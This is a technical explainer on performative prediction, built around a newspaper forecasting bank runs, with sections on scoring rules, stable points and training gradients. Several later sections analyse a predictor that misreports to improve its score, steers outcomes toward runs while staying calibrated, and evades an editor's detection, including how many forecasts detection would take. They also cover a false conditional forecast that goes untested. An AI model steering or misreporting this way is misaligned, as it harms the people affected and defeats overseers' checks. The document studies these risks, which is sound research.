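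For a probability forecast under the Brier score, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, and the earth mover's distance between two biased coins is the difference between their biases. The condition therefore requires the slope of $f$ to stay below 1 in absolute value, and the bank's $f$ does not meet this requirement.

Failing the condition does not prove that there are several stable points. If a second bank had calmer depositors, so that a run was three percentage points less likely at every forecast, its curve would have the same slopes as before but meet the diagonal only once, at about 0.056.

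### Two basins and a threshold

The slope of the bank's reaction function is $f'(p) = -4.5p^2 + 4.8p - 0.035$, which is 0.4 at $p = 0.1$, about 1.2 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. Close to a stable point, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from that point by the slope. The distance shrinks by 60% per round near 0.1 and by 36% near 0.9, but grows by about 22% near 0.6. The stable points at 0.1 and 0.9 are therefore attracting, while the one at 0.6 is repelling.

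| Round of retraining | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, starting from 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.476 | 0.446 | 0.367 | 0.166 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| Forecast, starting from 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.660 | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.785 | 0.860 | 0.892 |

The *basin* (or region of attraction) of a stable point is the set of starting forecasts that retraining leads to that point. Every forecast below 0.6 is in the basin of 0.1, and every forecast above 0.6 is in that of 0.9. Two newspapers that start at 0.599 and 0.601 would stay within two percentage points of each other for the first ten rounds but end up 80 points apart.

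A forecast of 0.6 passes the same calibration tests as the other two, but a newspaper using ordinary retraining would not stay at that forecast. A run rate estimated from 1,000 banks has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, and later rounds of retraining would amplify the error. If a newspaper has printed 0.6 for years, something other than ordinary retraining is probably keeping the forecast there.

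### Basins, thresholds and mixtures in richer models

When a model has many parameters, the basins can't be found by looking at a graph. Dong, Zhang and Ratliff (2023) estimate them in *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* for repeated gradient descent, where the model takes small steps towards a better fit instead of refitting completely. They treat this as a disturbed version of an ideal process that descends the performative risk itself. Around each local minimum of that risk, they find a region from which the real process moves exponentially fast to a neighbourhood of the minimum and then stays there. The conditions limit how unevenly the risk curves and how strongly the data shift counteracts the descent. The region is a conservative estimate, so the true basin may be larger, and Dong and colleagues note that the conditions are hard to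 check in practice.

One of their examples is a yes-or-no event with squared error and an S-shaped reaction function, which has stable points at 0 and 1. Solving for the other point where the forecast equals the resulting probability gives a threshold of about 0.23, so a first forecast of 0.3 would end in certainty that the event will happen. The guarantee can be loose because stable points need not be minima of the risk. In the bank example, the local minimum nearest to the stable point 0.1 is at about 0.03.

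Perdomo and colleagues also showed that a stable point exists for any finite sensitivity if the parameters lie in a closed and bounded set and the loss is convex and continuous. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a stable point becomes PPAD-complete once $\rho$ exceeds 1 by a margin comparable to the precision required. The problem is then as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which nobody knows an efficient method. This result applies to the worst case with many parameters. A newspaper that needs to find only one probability can start with two forecasts that have a stable point between them and keep halving the interval.

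If reactions can change abruptly with the forecast, there may be no stable model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, address this by letting the predictor choose at random among several models. In a *stable mixture*, no single model would have had a lower average loss on the data the mixture produced. For the depositors in the first section, the probability of a run is 0.8 after any forecast below 0.5 and 0.2 after any other. If a newspaper tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 0.49 and 0.5, runs happen half the time. The best fixed forecast on the resulting data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, and the newspaper's own loss is only about 0.003 higher.

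Farina and Perdomo proved that approximately stable mixtures exist for every distribution map, with no continuity assumption. Any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss comes to match or beat that of the best fixed model in hindsight, finds such a mixture. The mixture is a random choice among all the models the algorithm has deployed. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), they derive existence directly from the minimax theorem of game theory and cut the number of deployments to roughly the number of parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. They also show that if $\rho \le 1$, the models in a slightly stricter kind of mixture can be averaged into one stable model.

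Allowing mixtures guarantees that a stable solution exists, but it also increases the number of stable solutions. Each stable point does at least as well as any alternative on the data it produces, so choosing among stable points at random, with any probabilities, gives a stable mixture. The newspaper could print 0.1 for three banks in ten and 0.9 for the rest, or use any other proportions, and its forecasts would still be stable.

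Several predictors may also influence the same outcome. In *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022) give the example of competing map services whose travel-time forecasts jointly determine the traffic. They prove that a joint stable point exists and is unique if the total influence is weak enough. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) record who influences whom in a *reflexivity matrix* $\Gamma$ with entries $\Gamma_{ij} = a_{ij}/\mu_i$. Here $a_{ij}$ measures how much predictor $j$'s deployment can disturb the gradient of predictor $i$'s loss, and $\mu_i$ is the curvature of that loss. The *spectral radius* of $\Gamma$ is the factor by which the network multiplies a disturbance each round in the long run. If it is below 1, the joint stable point is unique and retraining converges to it.

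Suppose two newspapers have the same readers, and a one-point rise in either forecast raises the probability of a run by 0.6 points. Each newspaper alone would satisfy the condition for a unique stable point. Together they have a spectral radius of 1.2, since a one-point rise in both forecasts raises the probability by 1.2 points. Adding forecasters can therefore raise the spectral radius above 1 even if none of them is very influential.

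Above the threshold, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct systems in which every predictor that learns only from its own observations does badly for a long time, because noise prevents it from telling which of two possible systems it is in. Each of these systems has just one stable point, so the result doesn't show that there can be several.

| Result | Existence | Convergence | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
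| Perdomo and colleagues, $\rho < 1$ | Exactly one stable model | Retraining, from any start | No choice to make |
| Perdomo and colleagues, any finite sensitivity | At least one | Not guaranteed | Not addressed |
| Dong and colleagues | Assumes local minima of the risk | Gradient descent, to a neighbourhood | Links starting points to destinations |
| Anagnostides and colleagues, $\rho > 1$ | At least one | No efficient method in the worst case, as far as anyone knows | Not addressed |
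| Mahrous and Di Pietro, spectral radius below 1 | Exactly one joint stable point | Retraining, from any start | No choice to make |
| Farina and Perdomo | Always a stable mixture | Any no-regret algorithm | Not addressed |

### Bank runs

Economists have an established model in which a sound bank has two possible futures. In Diamond and Dybvig (1983), *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, people deposit money without knowing whether they will need it early or late. The bank invests each unit in a project that returns $R > 1$ if it runs to the end, and only the original unit if the bank interrupts it. Depositors who withdraw early receive $r_1 > 1$ each until the money runs out, and those who wait share what is left. If a fraction $w$ of deposits leaves early, each unit that stays receives

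$$\max\left\{\frac{R\,(1 - r_1 w)}{1-w},\; 0\right\}$$

Suppose $R = 2$, $r_1 = 1.2$, and a quarter of depositors need their money early. If only they withdraw, the others receive 1.87 by waiting, which is better than the 1.2 they would get by withdrawing. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can pay only 83% of them, and anyone who waits gets nothing. Waiting and withdrawing pay equally when the fraction who withdraw, $w$, is two thirds.

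Now suppose a newspaper forecasts $w$ and depositors believe it. If the forecast is below two thirds, the patient depositors wait and a quarter of deposits are withdrawn. If it is higher, everyone withdraws. A forecast of a quarter and a forecast that everyone will withdraw are therefore both exactly right. At two thirds, the reaction function jumps from below the diagonal to above it, so its sensitivity is infinite and no uniqueness theorem applies.

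Diamond and Dybvig trace bank runs to a shift in expectations, which "could depend on almost anything". In their model, a run leaves every depositor worse off than if the bank had never existed. People may still deposit if they think a run is unlikely enough.

Some policies remove the second stable point. A bank that paid only $r_1 = 1$ would be safe, but it would offer nothing that depositors could not get by investing directly. A bank can also promise to suspend withdrawals once the expected quarter of depositors has withdrawn, so a patient depositor gains nothing by running. This works if the bank knows how many people will need money early. Diamond and Dybvig show that government deposit insurance can do better if the bank doesn't know. Each policy changes the reaction function so that only the calm forecast comes true.

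They also discuss a rival view, dating to Irving Fisher in 1911, that depositors run because the bank's risky assets no longer cover what it owes. If so, the balance sheet largely determines the probability of a run, and a public forecast can do little to change it. Weak banks would suffer more runs under either view, so a history of bank runs is consistent with both. The views differ on what a reassuring forecast would do for a bank about to suffer a run.

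### Credit ratings

*Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) studies a forecast that affects its subject more directly. A credit rating forecasts default, and many loans charge more interest when the rating falls. In a 2002 survey by the rating agency Moody's, 87.5% of firms reported having such terms in their contracts. In Manso's model, higher interest leads a firm's owners to default sooner, which raises the probability of default and justifies the lower rating.

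The agency in the model cares only about accuracy, yet the same firm with the same business can have several accurate ratings. In the *soft* equilibrium, ratings are higher, interest is lower and default is less likely than in the *tough* equilibrium. In the main numerical example of the 2011 working version, expected losses from bankruptcy are about 10% of the firm's assets in the tough equilibrium and almost nothing in the soft one.

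Manso also shows that small shocks change ratings gradually when the equilibrium is unique, but can cause a downgrade of many steps or immediate default when there are several. Analysts call this a *credit cliff*. The bank example also has a cliff. If depositors become five percentage points more nervous at every forecast, the calm stable point moves up from 0.1 to 0.24. If they become another half point more nervous, the curve no longer touches the diagonal there, and retraining slowly moves the forecast to 1.

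The evidence that ratings affect borrowing costs is good. Manso cites a natural experiment from April 1982, when Moody's split its grades more finely, so that an A-rated firm became A1, A2 or A3. Bond yields moved in the direction of the new labels, although the firms had not changed. But this shows only that the reaction function slopes upwards. For more than one stable point to exist, a one-point rise in the forecast probability of default would have to raise the actual probability by more than one point over some range.

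### How common is strong reinforcement?

There are reasonable grounds to think multiple stable points are rare. Most readers only half believe a forecast, and most outcomes depend largely on things other than the forecast. Many reactions also push the outcome away from what was forecast. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from public schools in Wisconsin, which help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff graduate more often than those just above it. This reaction is strong and discontinuous, but because it pushes outcomes away from the forecast, it can only remove stable points.

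Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a more general argument. The average outcome in his model is $\alpha f^* + \beta h$, where $h$ is the deployed prediction, $f^*$ is a *stable signal* that does not depend on the model, and $\beta$ now measures the strength of the feedback. For example, $f^*$ could be the quality of a video and $h$ its predicted viewing time, which affects how prominently the platform displays the video. For every $\beta$ except 1, there is exactly one stable point, $\alpha f^*/(1-\beta)$. Strong feedback can make plain retraining diverge, but a large enough penalty on large predictions restores convergence, to a point still proportional to the signal.

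This is less reassuring for probabilities, because their limits can create additional stable points. The linear reaction $2p - 0.5$, cut off at 0 and 1, is stable at 0, 0.5 and 1. Viewing time has a limit too, since it can't be negative. If quality accounts for three minutes of viewing, the stable prediction is six minutes with $\beta = 0.5$ but an impossible minus six minutes with $\beta = 1.5$. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that penalties can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. Dividing each of the newspaper's retrained forecasts by 1.3 would leave a single resting point at a forecast of 0.069, where runs happen 8.9% of the time.

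One reason to think strong reinforcement is common is that people sometimes want to do what others do. Depositors and lenders do, and they all learn at once from a public forecast what to expect from each other. *Credit ratings and investments*, by Bayona, Peia and Vlahu, compared experimental markets with and without a rating agency. Ratings strongly affected where investors put their money, mainly by changing their beliefs about other investors rather than about the firms. Decisions based on a cutoff can also make the slope infinite. Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak influence "patently false in practice", citing studies of medicine, education and online search.

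However, a forecast's influence can be strong without being reinforcing, as the Wisconsin schools show. More than one stable point is plausible where a forecast coordinates people who gain by acting together, or where a bad forecast leads someone to withdraw support that was working. It is much less plausible where forecasts prompt help or reach people one at a time. Deposit insurance shows that the number of stable points can also change within one industry.

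### Evidence for several stable points

The simplest evidence of more than one stable point would be two groups of similar banks with very different forecasts, both calibrated. But the groups might differ in some way that the records don't show, which would raise the dispute between Fisher's view and Diamond and Dybvig's again. A temporary change in the forecast would be more informative. Suppose a printing error raises the forecast from 0.1 to 0.7 for a month. If retraining then takes it to 0.9 instead of back to 0.1, the starting point determined where the forecast settled, unless the scare itself damaged the banks.

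An investigator could also measure the reaction function. Under Hardt's linear model, two rounds of retraining are enough, because the ratio of successive changes in the forecast equals the strength of the feedback. For the bank, retraining from 0.65 gives a ratio of 1.18 and a projected stable point of 0.59, close to the true threshold. Retraining from 0.3 gives a ratio of 0.94 and an impossible projected probability of $-0.58$, because the curve is not a straight line. In ordinary records, a common shock can also move both the forecasts and the data, a problem Mahrous and Di Pietro raise for their matrix. Randomly varying what the newspaper prints would avoid this.

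One such measurement can also show that other accurate forecasts exist. Suppose a forecast of 0.6 is calibrated and the slope there is 1.2. Just below 0.6, a run is less likely than forecast. But a run can't be less likely than a forecast of 0, so a continuous curve must meet the diagonal somewhere between 0 and 0.6. The same argument gives another meeting point above 0.6. The investigator could conclude that both a calmer and a more alarming forecast would be accurate, even if the newspaper had never printed either.

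## What picks one stable point over another

A newspaper that prints 0.9 for every bank could have got there in several ways. Its first forecast may have been high, with retraining doing the rest. It may have been looking for the best score. Or it may want the banks to fail. To compare these, put $f(p)$ in place of the fixed probability in the Brier formula:

$$L(p) = (p-f(p))^2 + f(p)\,(1-f(p))$$

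The first term is the forecast's miss, and the second is the uncertainty of the outcome.

| Announced $p$ | Runs happen | Expected squared error | Who would announce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 8.2% | 0.078 | A predictor after the best score that calm depositors allow |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.09 | Retraining that starts below 0.6, or a calibrated predictor that wants calm |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0.24 | Retraining that starts at exactly 0.6 |
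| 0.9 | 90% | 0.09 | Retraining that starts above 0.6, or a calibrated predictor that wants runs |
| 1 | 94.6% | 0.054 | A predictor after the best score of all |

The calm bank and the likely run have the same expected error, because a 10% event is exactly as hard to predict as a 90% event. A predictor whose objective favors the run can therefore announce 0.9 instead of 0.1 without increasing its expected error, and even a very slight preference is enough to decide between the two.

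### Starting conditions

Ordinary retraining fits the latest data without comparing the stable points at 0.1 and 0.9, so which one it reaches depends on where it starts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the procedure as beginning from "an arbitrary initialization", which is harmless where every start leads to the same stable point. In the bank example, however, the initialization determines whether one bank in ten suffers a run or nine in ten do.

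If the choice of stable point depends on accidents of initialisation, nobody is optimising it. Oesterheld and colleagues think an AI system that works this way could be safer than one that picks the stable point with the best score.

Where retraining happens to start can also lead to a bad outcome. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both attracting stable points, and 0.8 is the threshold between them. With no forecast, the startup's chance would be 0.4. Retraining from there goes to 0.31, then 0.23, and on down to 0.1, even though a forecast of 0.9 would also have been accurate. In the bank example a low starting point spares the depositors, but here it leaves the founder with a startup that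 will probably fail.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) calls this danger *equilibrium selection risk*. Deploying a system may move everyone from one basin of attraction into another where they are worse off. The paper treats this risk as separate from the usual worries about an AI system's goals or abilities, because details such as the timing, scale and interface of a launch may determine which basin they end up in. Developers choose these details early, when they know least about the consequences.

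Random errors can also determine which stable point the system settles at. A stable point is *stochastically stable* if the share of time the system spends there in the long run does not shrink to zero as the noise does. In the bank example, only 0.1 is stochastically stable. To escape from 0.1, an unlucky series of samples would have to move the forecast up 50 points against a pull of up to 5.4 points per round, whereas escaping from 0.9 takes a move of only 30 points down against a pull of at most 2.2. This difference matters for a newspaper that retrains on twenty banks per round. With a thousand banks per round, neither escape would happen in practice, so the starting forecast determines which stable point the system reaches.

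### The forecast with the best score

Now take a predictor that has access to the reaction function and optimizes only its score after publication. It announces 1, the performative optimum. Compared with announcing 0.9, this adds 0.003 to the expected error because the forecast is slightly wrong, but removes 0.039 because the outcome is more certain, so its expected error is lower than at any stable point.

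The predictor's best-scoring forecast is at the high end of the scale only because the outcome is more certain there. A run follows a forecast of 1 with probability 94.6%, which is closer to certainty than the 8.1% chance of a run after a forecast of 0. A small difference in how depositors behave can move the same predictor to the other end of the scale. At the second bank from the previous section, where a run is three points less likely at every forecast, the best-scoring forecast is about 0.02, and runs happen 5% of the time.

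The direction is the same under the log score, but the numbers differ. A forecast of 1 incurs an infinite loss whenever a bank survives, so the predictor stops at about 0.973, and runs happen 93.7% of the time.

Setting the derivative of $L(p)$ to zero shows why a stable point hardly ever has the best score. At the best forecast strictly between 0 and 1,

$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

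The left-hand side is the forecast's error. The right-hand side is the strength of the depositors' reaction times the forecast's distance from even odds. At a stable point the left-hand side is zero, so a stable point can be optimal only if the reaction function is flat there or the forecast is exactly one half, and either would be a coincidence. Oesterheld and colleagues proved this for all sufficiently smooth strictly proper scoring rules and any number of outcomes. If one draws the reaction function at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability that an optimal report inside the range is also a stable point is zero. A stable point can be suboptimal even when it is the only one. For every strictly proper rule, they construct a reaction function with a slope below 1 and a single stable point, at which the forecaster could still do better by misreporting.

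Accuracy at a stable point is therefore evidence against the objective of improving the score alone. The slope of the bank's reaction function at 0.9 is 0.64, so a predictor that accounted for its influence and optimized only its score would predict a higher number. A predictor that stays at 0.9 probably either doesn't account for its influence or has a different objective. It could still be the product of ordinary retraining or a calibrated predictor whose objective is to cause runs, which are the two cases we most wanted to tell apart.

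### How far the best score is from the truth

The same equation limits how inaccurate a score-maximiser can be. If the slope of $f$ stays between $-k$ and $k$, the best Brier forecast misses the true probability by at most $k/2$, because no forecast is more than one half away from even odds. For the log score, the limit is about $0.22k$. If $k$ is below 1, there is only one stable point, and the best Brier forecast is within $k/(2(1-k))$ of it.

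For example, suppose the only stable point is 0.7 and the slope is 0.25 everywhere. The best Brier forecast is then 0.8, and the event happens 72.5% of the time. The forecaster overstates the probability by 7.5 points to lower its expected error from 0.21 to 0.205. The gain is small, but a forecaster that optimizes only its score will still choose 0.8. When Oesterheld and colleagues computed the worst cases for straight-line reactions, the gap between the forecast and the actual probability reached the limits exactly for slopes up to 0.5. For steeper reactions the largest gap shrinks, because the reaction keeps the actual probability close to the forecast.

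They also simulated forecasts over five outcomes. Each reaction was a random matrix that turned the announced probabilities into true ones, so the strength of the influence varied by chance. Of 1,000 random cases, 52 took too long to solve. In the other 948, the optimal report was on average 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the stable point. These are straight-line distances across all five probabilities, so 0.100 could mean that one probability is 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. A quarter of the cases had a distance below 0.042 and a quarter had one above 0.138. The position of the stable point mattered somewhat more than the strength of the influence, and errors were larger when the stable point was far from equal odds. The average shows that the problem isn't confined to contrived cases, but it doesn't predict the size of any actual forecaster's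 error, because nobody has measured real reactions to forecasts over five outcomes.

### Rules that force near-honest reports

Perhaps a better scoring rule could remove the temptation. For yes-or-no events, one can. Let the expected score, where higher is better, be

$$S(p,q) = e^{Kp}\left(\tfrac{1}{K} + q - p\right)$$

when the forecast is $p$ and the true probability is $q$. This rule is strictly proper, and repeating the calculation above with $q = f(p)$ gives a miss of $f'(p)/K$. Whoever runs the contest can therefore make the miss as small as they like by choosing a large $K$. The bank's maximum slope is about 1.25, so $K = 125$ keeps the best report within one point of the truth. The predictor then announces 0.913, and runs happen 90.8% of the time.

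The predictor is now nearly honest, but it still favours higher stable points. An honest report at a stable point $p$ scores $e^{Kp}/K$, which grows with $p$, so 0.9 scores $e^{100}$ times as much as 0.1. A mirror-image rule that used $1-p$ would favour 0.1 just as strongly.

Under any strictly proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event, the stable point with the best expected score is always the lowest or the highest one. For a fixed report, the expected score is a straight line as a function of the true probability. An honest forecaster always gets the highest of these lines, so their expected score follows a curve that bends upwards. The stable point 0.6 is a weighted average of the other two, three eighths of 0.1 and five eighths of 0.9, so its score is less than the same average of their scores, and at least one of them must score higher. The same argument applies to any stable point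 that lies between two others.

The exponential rule is also impractical. With $K = 125$, the same small mistake is penalized about a billion times more heavily when the true probability is two thirds than when it is one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with this kind of guarantee has penalties that vary exponentially. They remark that nobody could pay a human expert that way, and that an AI model trained with such a rule might forecast badly wherever the penalties were small. With three or more outcomes, even impractical rules fail, because some inaccuracy remains under every rule. When the forecaster's influence is small, that inaccuracy grows at least in proportion to the influence.

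### A pull towards predictable outcomes

The common scoring rules treat the two outcomes alike, so a forecaster that takes its influence into account gains by moving the true probability towards 0 or 1. In information theory terms, it prefers outcomes with low *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay on AI systems that only answer questions, calls it a major concern that scoring these systems on accuracy rewards them for using their answers to make the world more predictable. The essay adds that attempts to do this could be very dangerous even if they never reached a stable point.

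A predictable world can be a good one. The second bank's depositors, for example, would welcome a predictor that made runs rarer. But the score doesn't measure whether the outcome is good for them, so an equally predictable disaster would score just as well.

The pull doesn't depend on self-fulfilling forecasts either. Suppose a newspaper publishes two forecasts of the probability of a run on a troubled bank, one if the central bank lends to it and one if it doesn't. The true probability is 0.3 with the loan and 0.95 without it, and no forecast can change either number. The central bank chooses the option with the lower forecast, and the newspaper gets a Brier score for that option only. If the newspaper reports the true probabilities, the central bank lends and the newspaper's expected error is 0.21. If it instead forecasts a 99% chance of a run with the loan, the central bank refuses to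 lend. Runs then happen 95% of the time, as the other forecast said, and the newspaper's expected error is 0.0475. The false forecast is never tested because the central bank doesn't make the loan.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) prove a general impossibility result that covers such cases. Ordinary proper scoring rules do not ensure correct forecasts even when the probabilities being forecast don't depend on the forecast, because the forecast still affects which of those probabilities the score tests.

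All of this applies to a predictor that accounts for the effects of its own reports. The next section covers whether training would produce one.

### What it costs to pursue an aim

Suppose a predictor has been announcing a 0.1 chance of a bank run, but its objective favors runs. If depositors react only to the latest forecast, it can announce 0.9 tomorrow. Runs will then follow nine times in ten, so the forecast will be accurate from the first day. An editor would certainly notice the jump, but the score would not penalize it, because the average loss stays at 0.09 and calibration stays perfect.

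The example is simpler because the stable points 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected error. In another city the two attracting stable points might be 0.1 and 0.7, with expected errors of 0.09 and 0.21. Choosing 0.7 would then add 0.12 to the predictor's expected error on every forecast. An editor whose records contained only forecasts of 0.7 still couldn't detect the increase, because the forecasts would be calibrated and the town's banks would just seem rather unpredictable.

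A benign objective can require a predictor to give up some accuracy. If a predictor's objective rewards both accuracy and preventing runs, forecasting 0.03, the best calm forecast, instead of 1 raises its expected Brier loss by 0.024 and prevents 86 runs per hundred banks. It would choose 0.03 only if its objective valued preventing a run at more than about 0.028 points of Brier loss. An objective that rewarded both accuracy and causing runs would create no such conflict, because a forecast of 1 gives both the best score and the most runs. An observer who saw a forecast of 1 therefore could not tell whether the predictor was optimizing for accuracy or for runs.

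Heitzig calls any rule a system uses to pick among self-fulfilling answers "a lever it could learn to pull" and proposes removing it by fixing the choice in advance. A later section covers this proposal with the other designs.

### When depositors react slowly

The predictor might not be able to jump from 0.1 to 0.9, because depositors could dismiss a forecast so different from yesterday's. It would then have to raise the forecast in small steps and give depositors time to adjust to each. At every step the forecast is $p$ but runs happen with probability $f(p)$, so the forecast is slightly wrong on the way up.

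As the forecast climbs from 0.1 to 0.6, runs are rarer than forecast, so every increase raises the forecast when the data support lowering it. The gap is widest at 0.3, where runs happen only 24.6% of the time. Between 0.6 and 0.9, runs are more common than forecast, by at most 2.2 points. That maximum occurs at a forecast of about 0.767, where runs happen 78.9% of the time.

We can estimate how many forecasts an editor would need to notice a gap. We assume that the banks are independent and that the editor uses a standard test, which raises a false alarm 5% of the time and should catch a real gap 80% of the time.

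| Where the editor looks | Gap | Forecasts needed |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts at 0.3 | 5.4 points | about 550 |
| All forecasts at 0.767 | 2.2 points | about 2,800 |
| Forecasts spread evenly from 0.6 to 0.9 | 1.5 points on average | about 6,500 |

A newspaper that issued 400 forecasts a year would need seven years if it stayed at the worst point of the upper half, or sixteen if it kept moving. Real bank runs aren't independent, because one bank's failure can frighten another's depositors, so the true numbers would be higher.

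Finding the gap in the upper half would prove little, because ordinary retraining misses there in the same direction and by the same amounts. Each round announces the run rate that the previous forecast produced. Once the forecast passes 0.6, a predictor whose objective favors runs can retrain in the ordinary way, and depositors' reactions will push the forecast higher. It needs that objective only in the lower half, and perhaps not even there. If a scare pushed the forecast to 0.599, the objective would have to add only a fraction of a point to determine where the forecast ended up. To detect steering, the editor should therefore look for forecasts that rise when retraining on the data would lower them.

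The slow route also raises the predictor's error along the way. A predictor that climbed from 0.1 to 0.9 at an even pace would have an average expected error of about 0.19, twice its usual 0.09. Almost all of the increase arises because banks with a middling risk of a run are hard to forecast; the misses themselves never add more than 0.003. The editor would see the loss double and then fall back, which could look like a difficult period for the banking sector.

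Inaccuracy might also weaken the predictor's influence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a model by Góis and colleagues in which people trust a predictor less after it has been wrong, and react less to its predictions. If the town's readers behaved this way, a predictor that missed by five points for long enough might never get them past 0.6.

### When there is only one stable point

Pursuing an aim is cheap for the bank because other accurate forecasts are available. With a single stable point $p^*$, any other outcome requires a forecast that is wrong and stays wrong. If the slope of the reaction function stays between $-k$ and $k$, with $k$ below 1, then

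$$|p-p^*| \le |p-f(p)| + |f(p)-f(p^*)| \le |p-f(p)| + k\,|p-p^*|$$

so that

$$|p-p^*| \le \frac{|p-f(p)|}{1-k}$$

Oesterheld and colleagues use this step to bound the distance between an optimal report and the stable point, but it holds for a forecaster with any objective. With $k = 0.5$, a newspaper that is accurate to within one point must be within two points of the only stable point, so it has almost no room to steer the outcome.

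Suppose the only stable point is 0.1, the reaction function is a straight line, and the predictor's objective is best met when 30% of banks suffer runs.

| Slope | Forecast that brings 30% | Miss | Forecasts needed to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 60 points | a handful |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 20 points | about 50 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 2.2 points | about 3,400 |

In the first two rows, a good calibration record is strong evidence that the predictor isn't pursuing this aim. In the last row it is weak evidence again, although there is still only one stable point. A weak reaction protects the editor, and having one stable point doesn't guarantee a weak reaction. The second bank is stable only at about 0.056, yet a forecast of 0.9 leads to runs 87% of the time. With that forecast, the predictor would move the run rate by about 81 points while missing by three points, an error that would take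 about 850 forecasts to notice.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper scoring rule, the best report can be almost the maximum possible distance from the only stable point. In one of their illustrations, the stable point is 0.8, and the reaction function has a slope of 0.97 below it. The best forecast under the Brier score is then 0. With that forecast, the event happens 2.4% of the time and the expected error is 0.024, compared with 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8, the only one that is exactly right.

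### How bad an accurate forecast can be

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that a stable point need not be close to what would have happened without a forecast. In his *Predicting perverse donors*, a rich donor has written you a cheque for £1,000,000 but asks you to predict the amount before handing it over. The donor will then replace it with a cheque for one pound less than you predict, down to a minimum of £0. The only accurate prediction is £0, and you get nothing. If the donor added a pound instead, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction would be £2,000,000.

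Neither the size of the original cheque nor the size of the adjustment matters. A donor who took off only a penny would still drive the accurate prediction to zero. If the donor could also impose fines, the accurate prediction would be the largest possible fine. Armstrong considers whether a looser standard of accuracy would help. If a prediction only had to be within a pound, every prediction from nothing to two million would pass, but one could easily change the example so that only predictions in some terrible region came that close.

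The donor's reaction function runs just below the diagonal and parallel to it, so the two meet only at the end of the range. The bank's reaction function also stays close to the diagonal, which is why a slight increase in nervousness was enough to remove the calm stable point.

The argument shows that accuracy sets no limit on harm beyond what the announcement can cause. It doesn't show that real stable points are often terrible, and Armstrong doesn't think most are. Donations usually follow long deliberation by several people, and nobody can give more money than they have. Where predictions do fulfil themselves, as in politics, the outcome is often already close, and the prediction shifts it slightly.

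Armstrong worries more about forecasts that make people consider something new. The owner of a company that makes $100,000 a year in profit asks a capable AI system to forecast next year's profit. If it answers zero, the owner may conclude that a disaster is coming and close the company. If it answers $10 million, the owner may look for the one project that could earn that much, cancel the others and put all the money into it. The project might then succeed because it finally has enough funding. Either forecast could come true exactly, and its accuracy would have little to do with how the company was doing before the owner asked.

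## Whether training can teach a predictor to steer

Printing 1 instead of 0.9 would improve the newspaper's score, but that matters only if training leads the predictor to make that change. There is a good argument that ordinary training never does. It adjusts the predictor to fit a set of records, in which each bank either suffered a run or didn't. Those outcomes have already happened, so the predictor can't lower its loss by changing them.

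### Two gradients

*Gradient descent* lowers a loss in small steps, each of which moves the parameters against the slope of the loss. In the bank example the only parameter is the forecast $p$. If runs have a fixed probability $q$, the slope of the expected Brier loss is

$$2(p-q)$$

If $q$ is replaced by $f(p)$ before differentiating, the slope gains a second term:

$$2\,(p-f(p)) + f'(p)\,(1-2p)$$

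The factor $1-2p$ is the loss after a run minus the loss after no run, and $f'(p)$ is the rate at which the chance of a run rises with the forecast. Their product is the rate at which the predictor's expected loss changes because the forecast affects whether a run happens.

| Forecast | Slope with outcomes held fixed | Slope through the world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
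| 0.55 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0 | −0.51 |

Training lowers the forecast where the slope is positive and raises it where the slope is negative. With outcomes held fixed, the slope is zero at all three stable points, so training doesn't move the forecast from them. When the slope includes the forecast's effect on outcomes, it isn't zero at any of them. Starting from 0.55, training with outcomes held fixed lowers the forecast to 0.1, while training that includes the forecast's effect raises it to 1.

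Ordinary training software treats each recorded outcome as a constant, so the slope it computes leaves out $f'(p)$. If each step subtracts half that slope, the new forecast is $p - (p - f(p)) = f(p)$, which is the same update as retraining in the earlier sections. Smaller steps lead to the same forecasts more slowly.

Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency* discusses this one-sided kind of optimisation, which other researchers had called "myopia" and "stop-gradients". Demski compares it to a Nash equilibrium, in which each player chooses the best reply to the others' strategies as if these were fixed, although the others know that player's strategy and have adapted to it. A stable point has the same form, since $p$ is the best reply to $f(p)$ even though $f(p)$ is a reaction to $p$.

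### Learning that takes outcomes as given

Oesterheld and colleagues show that, like retraining, some other ways of producing forecasts end at or near stable points.

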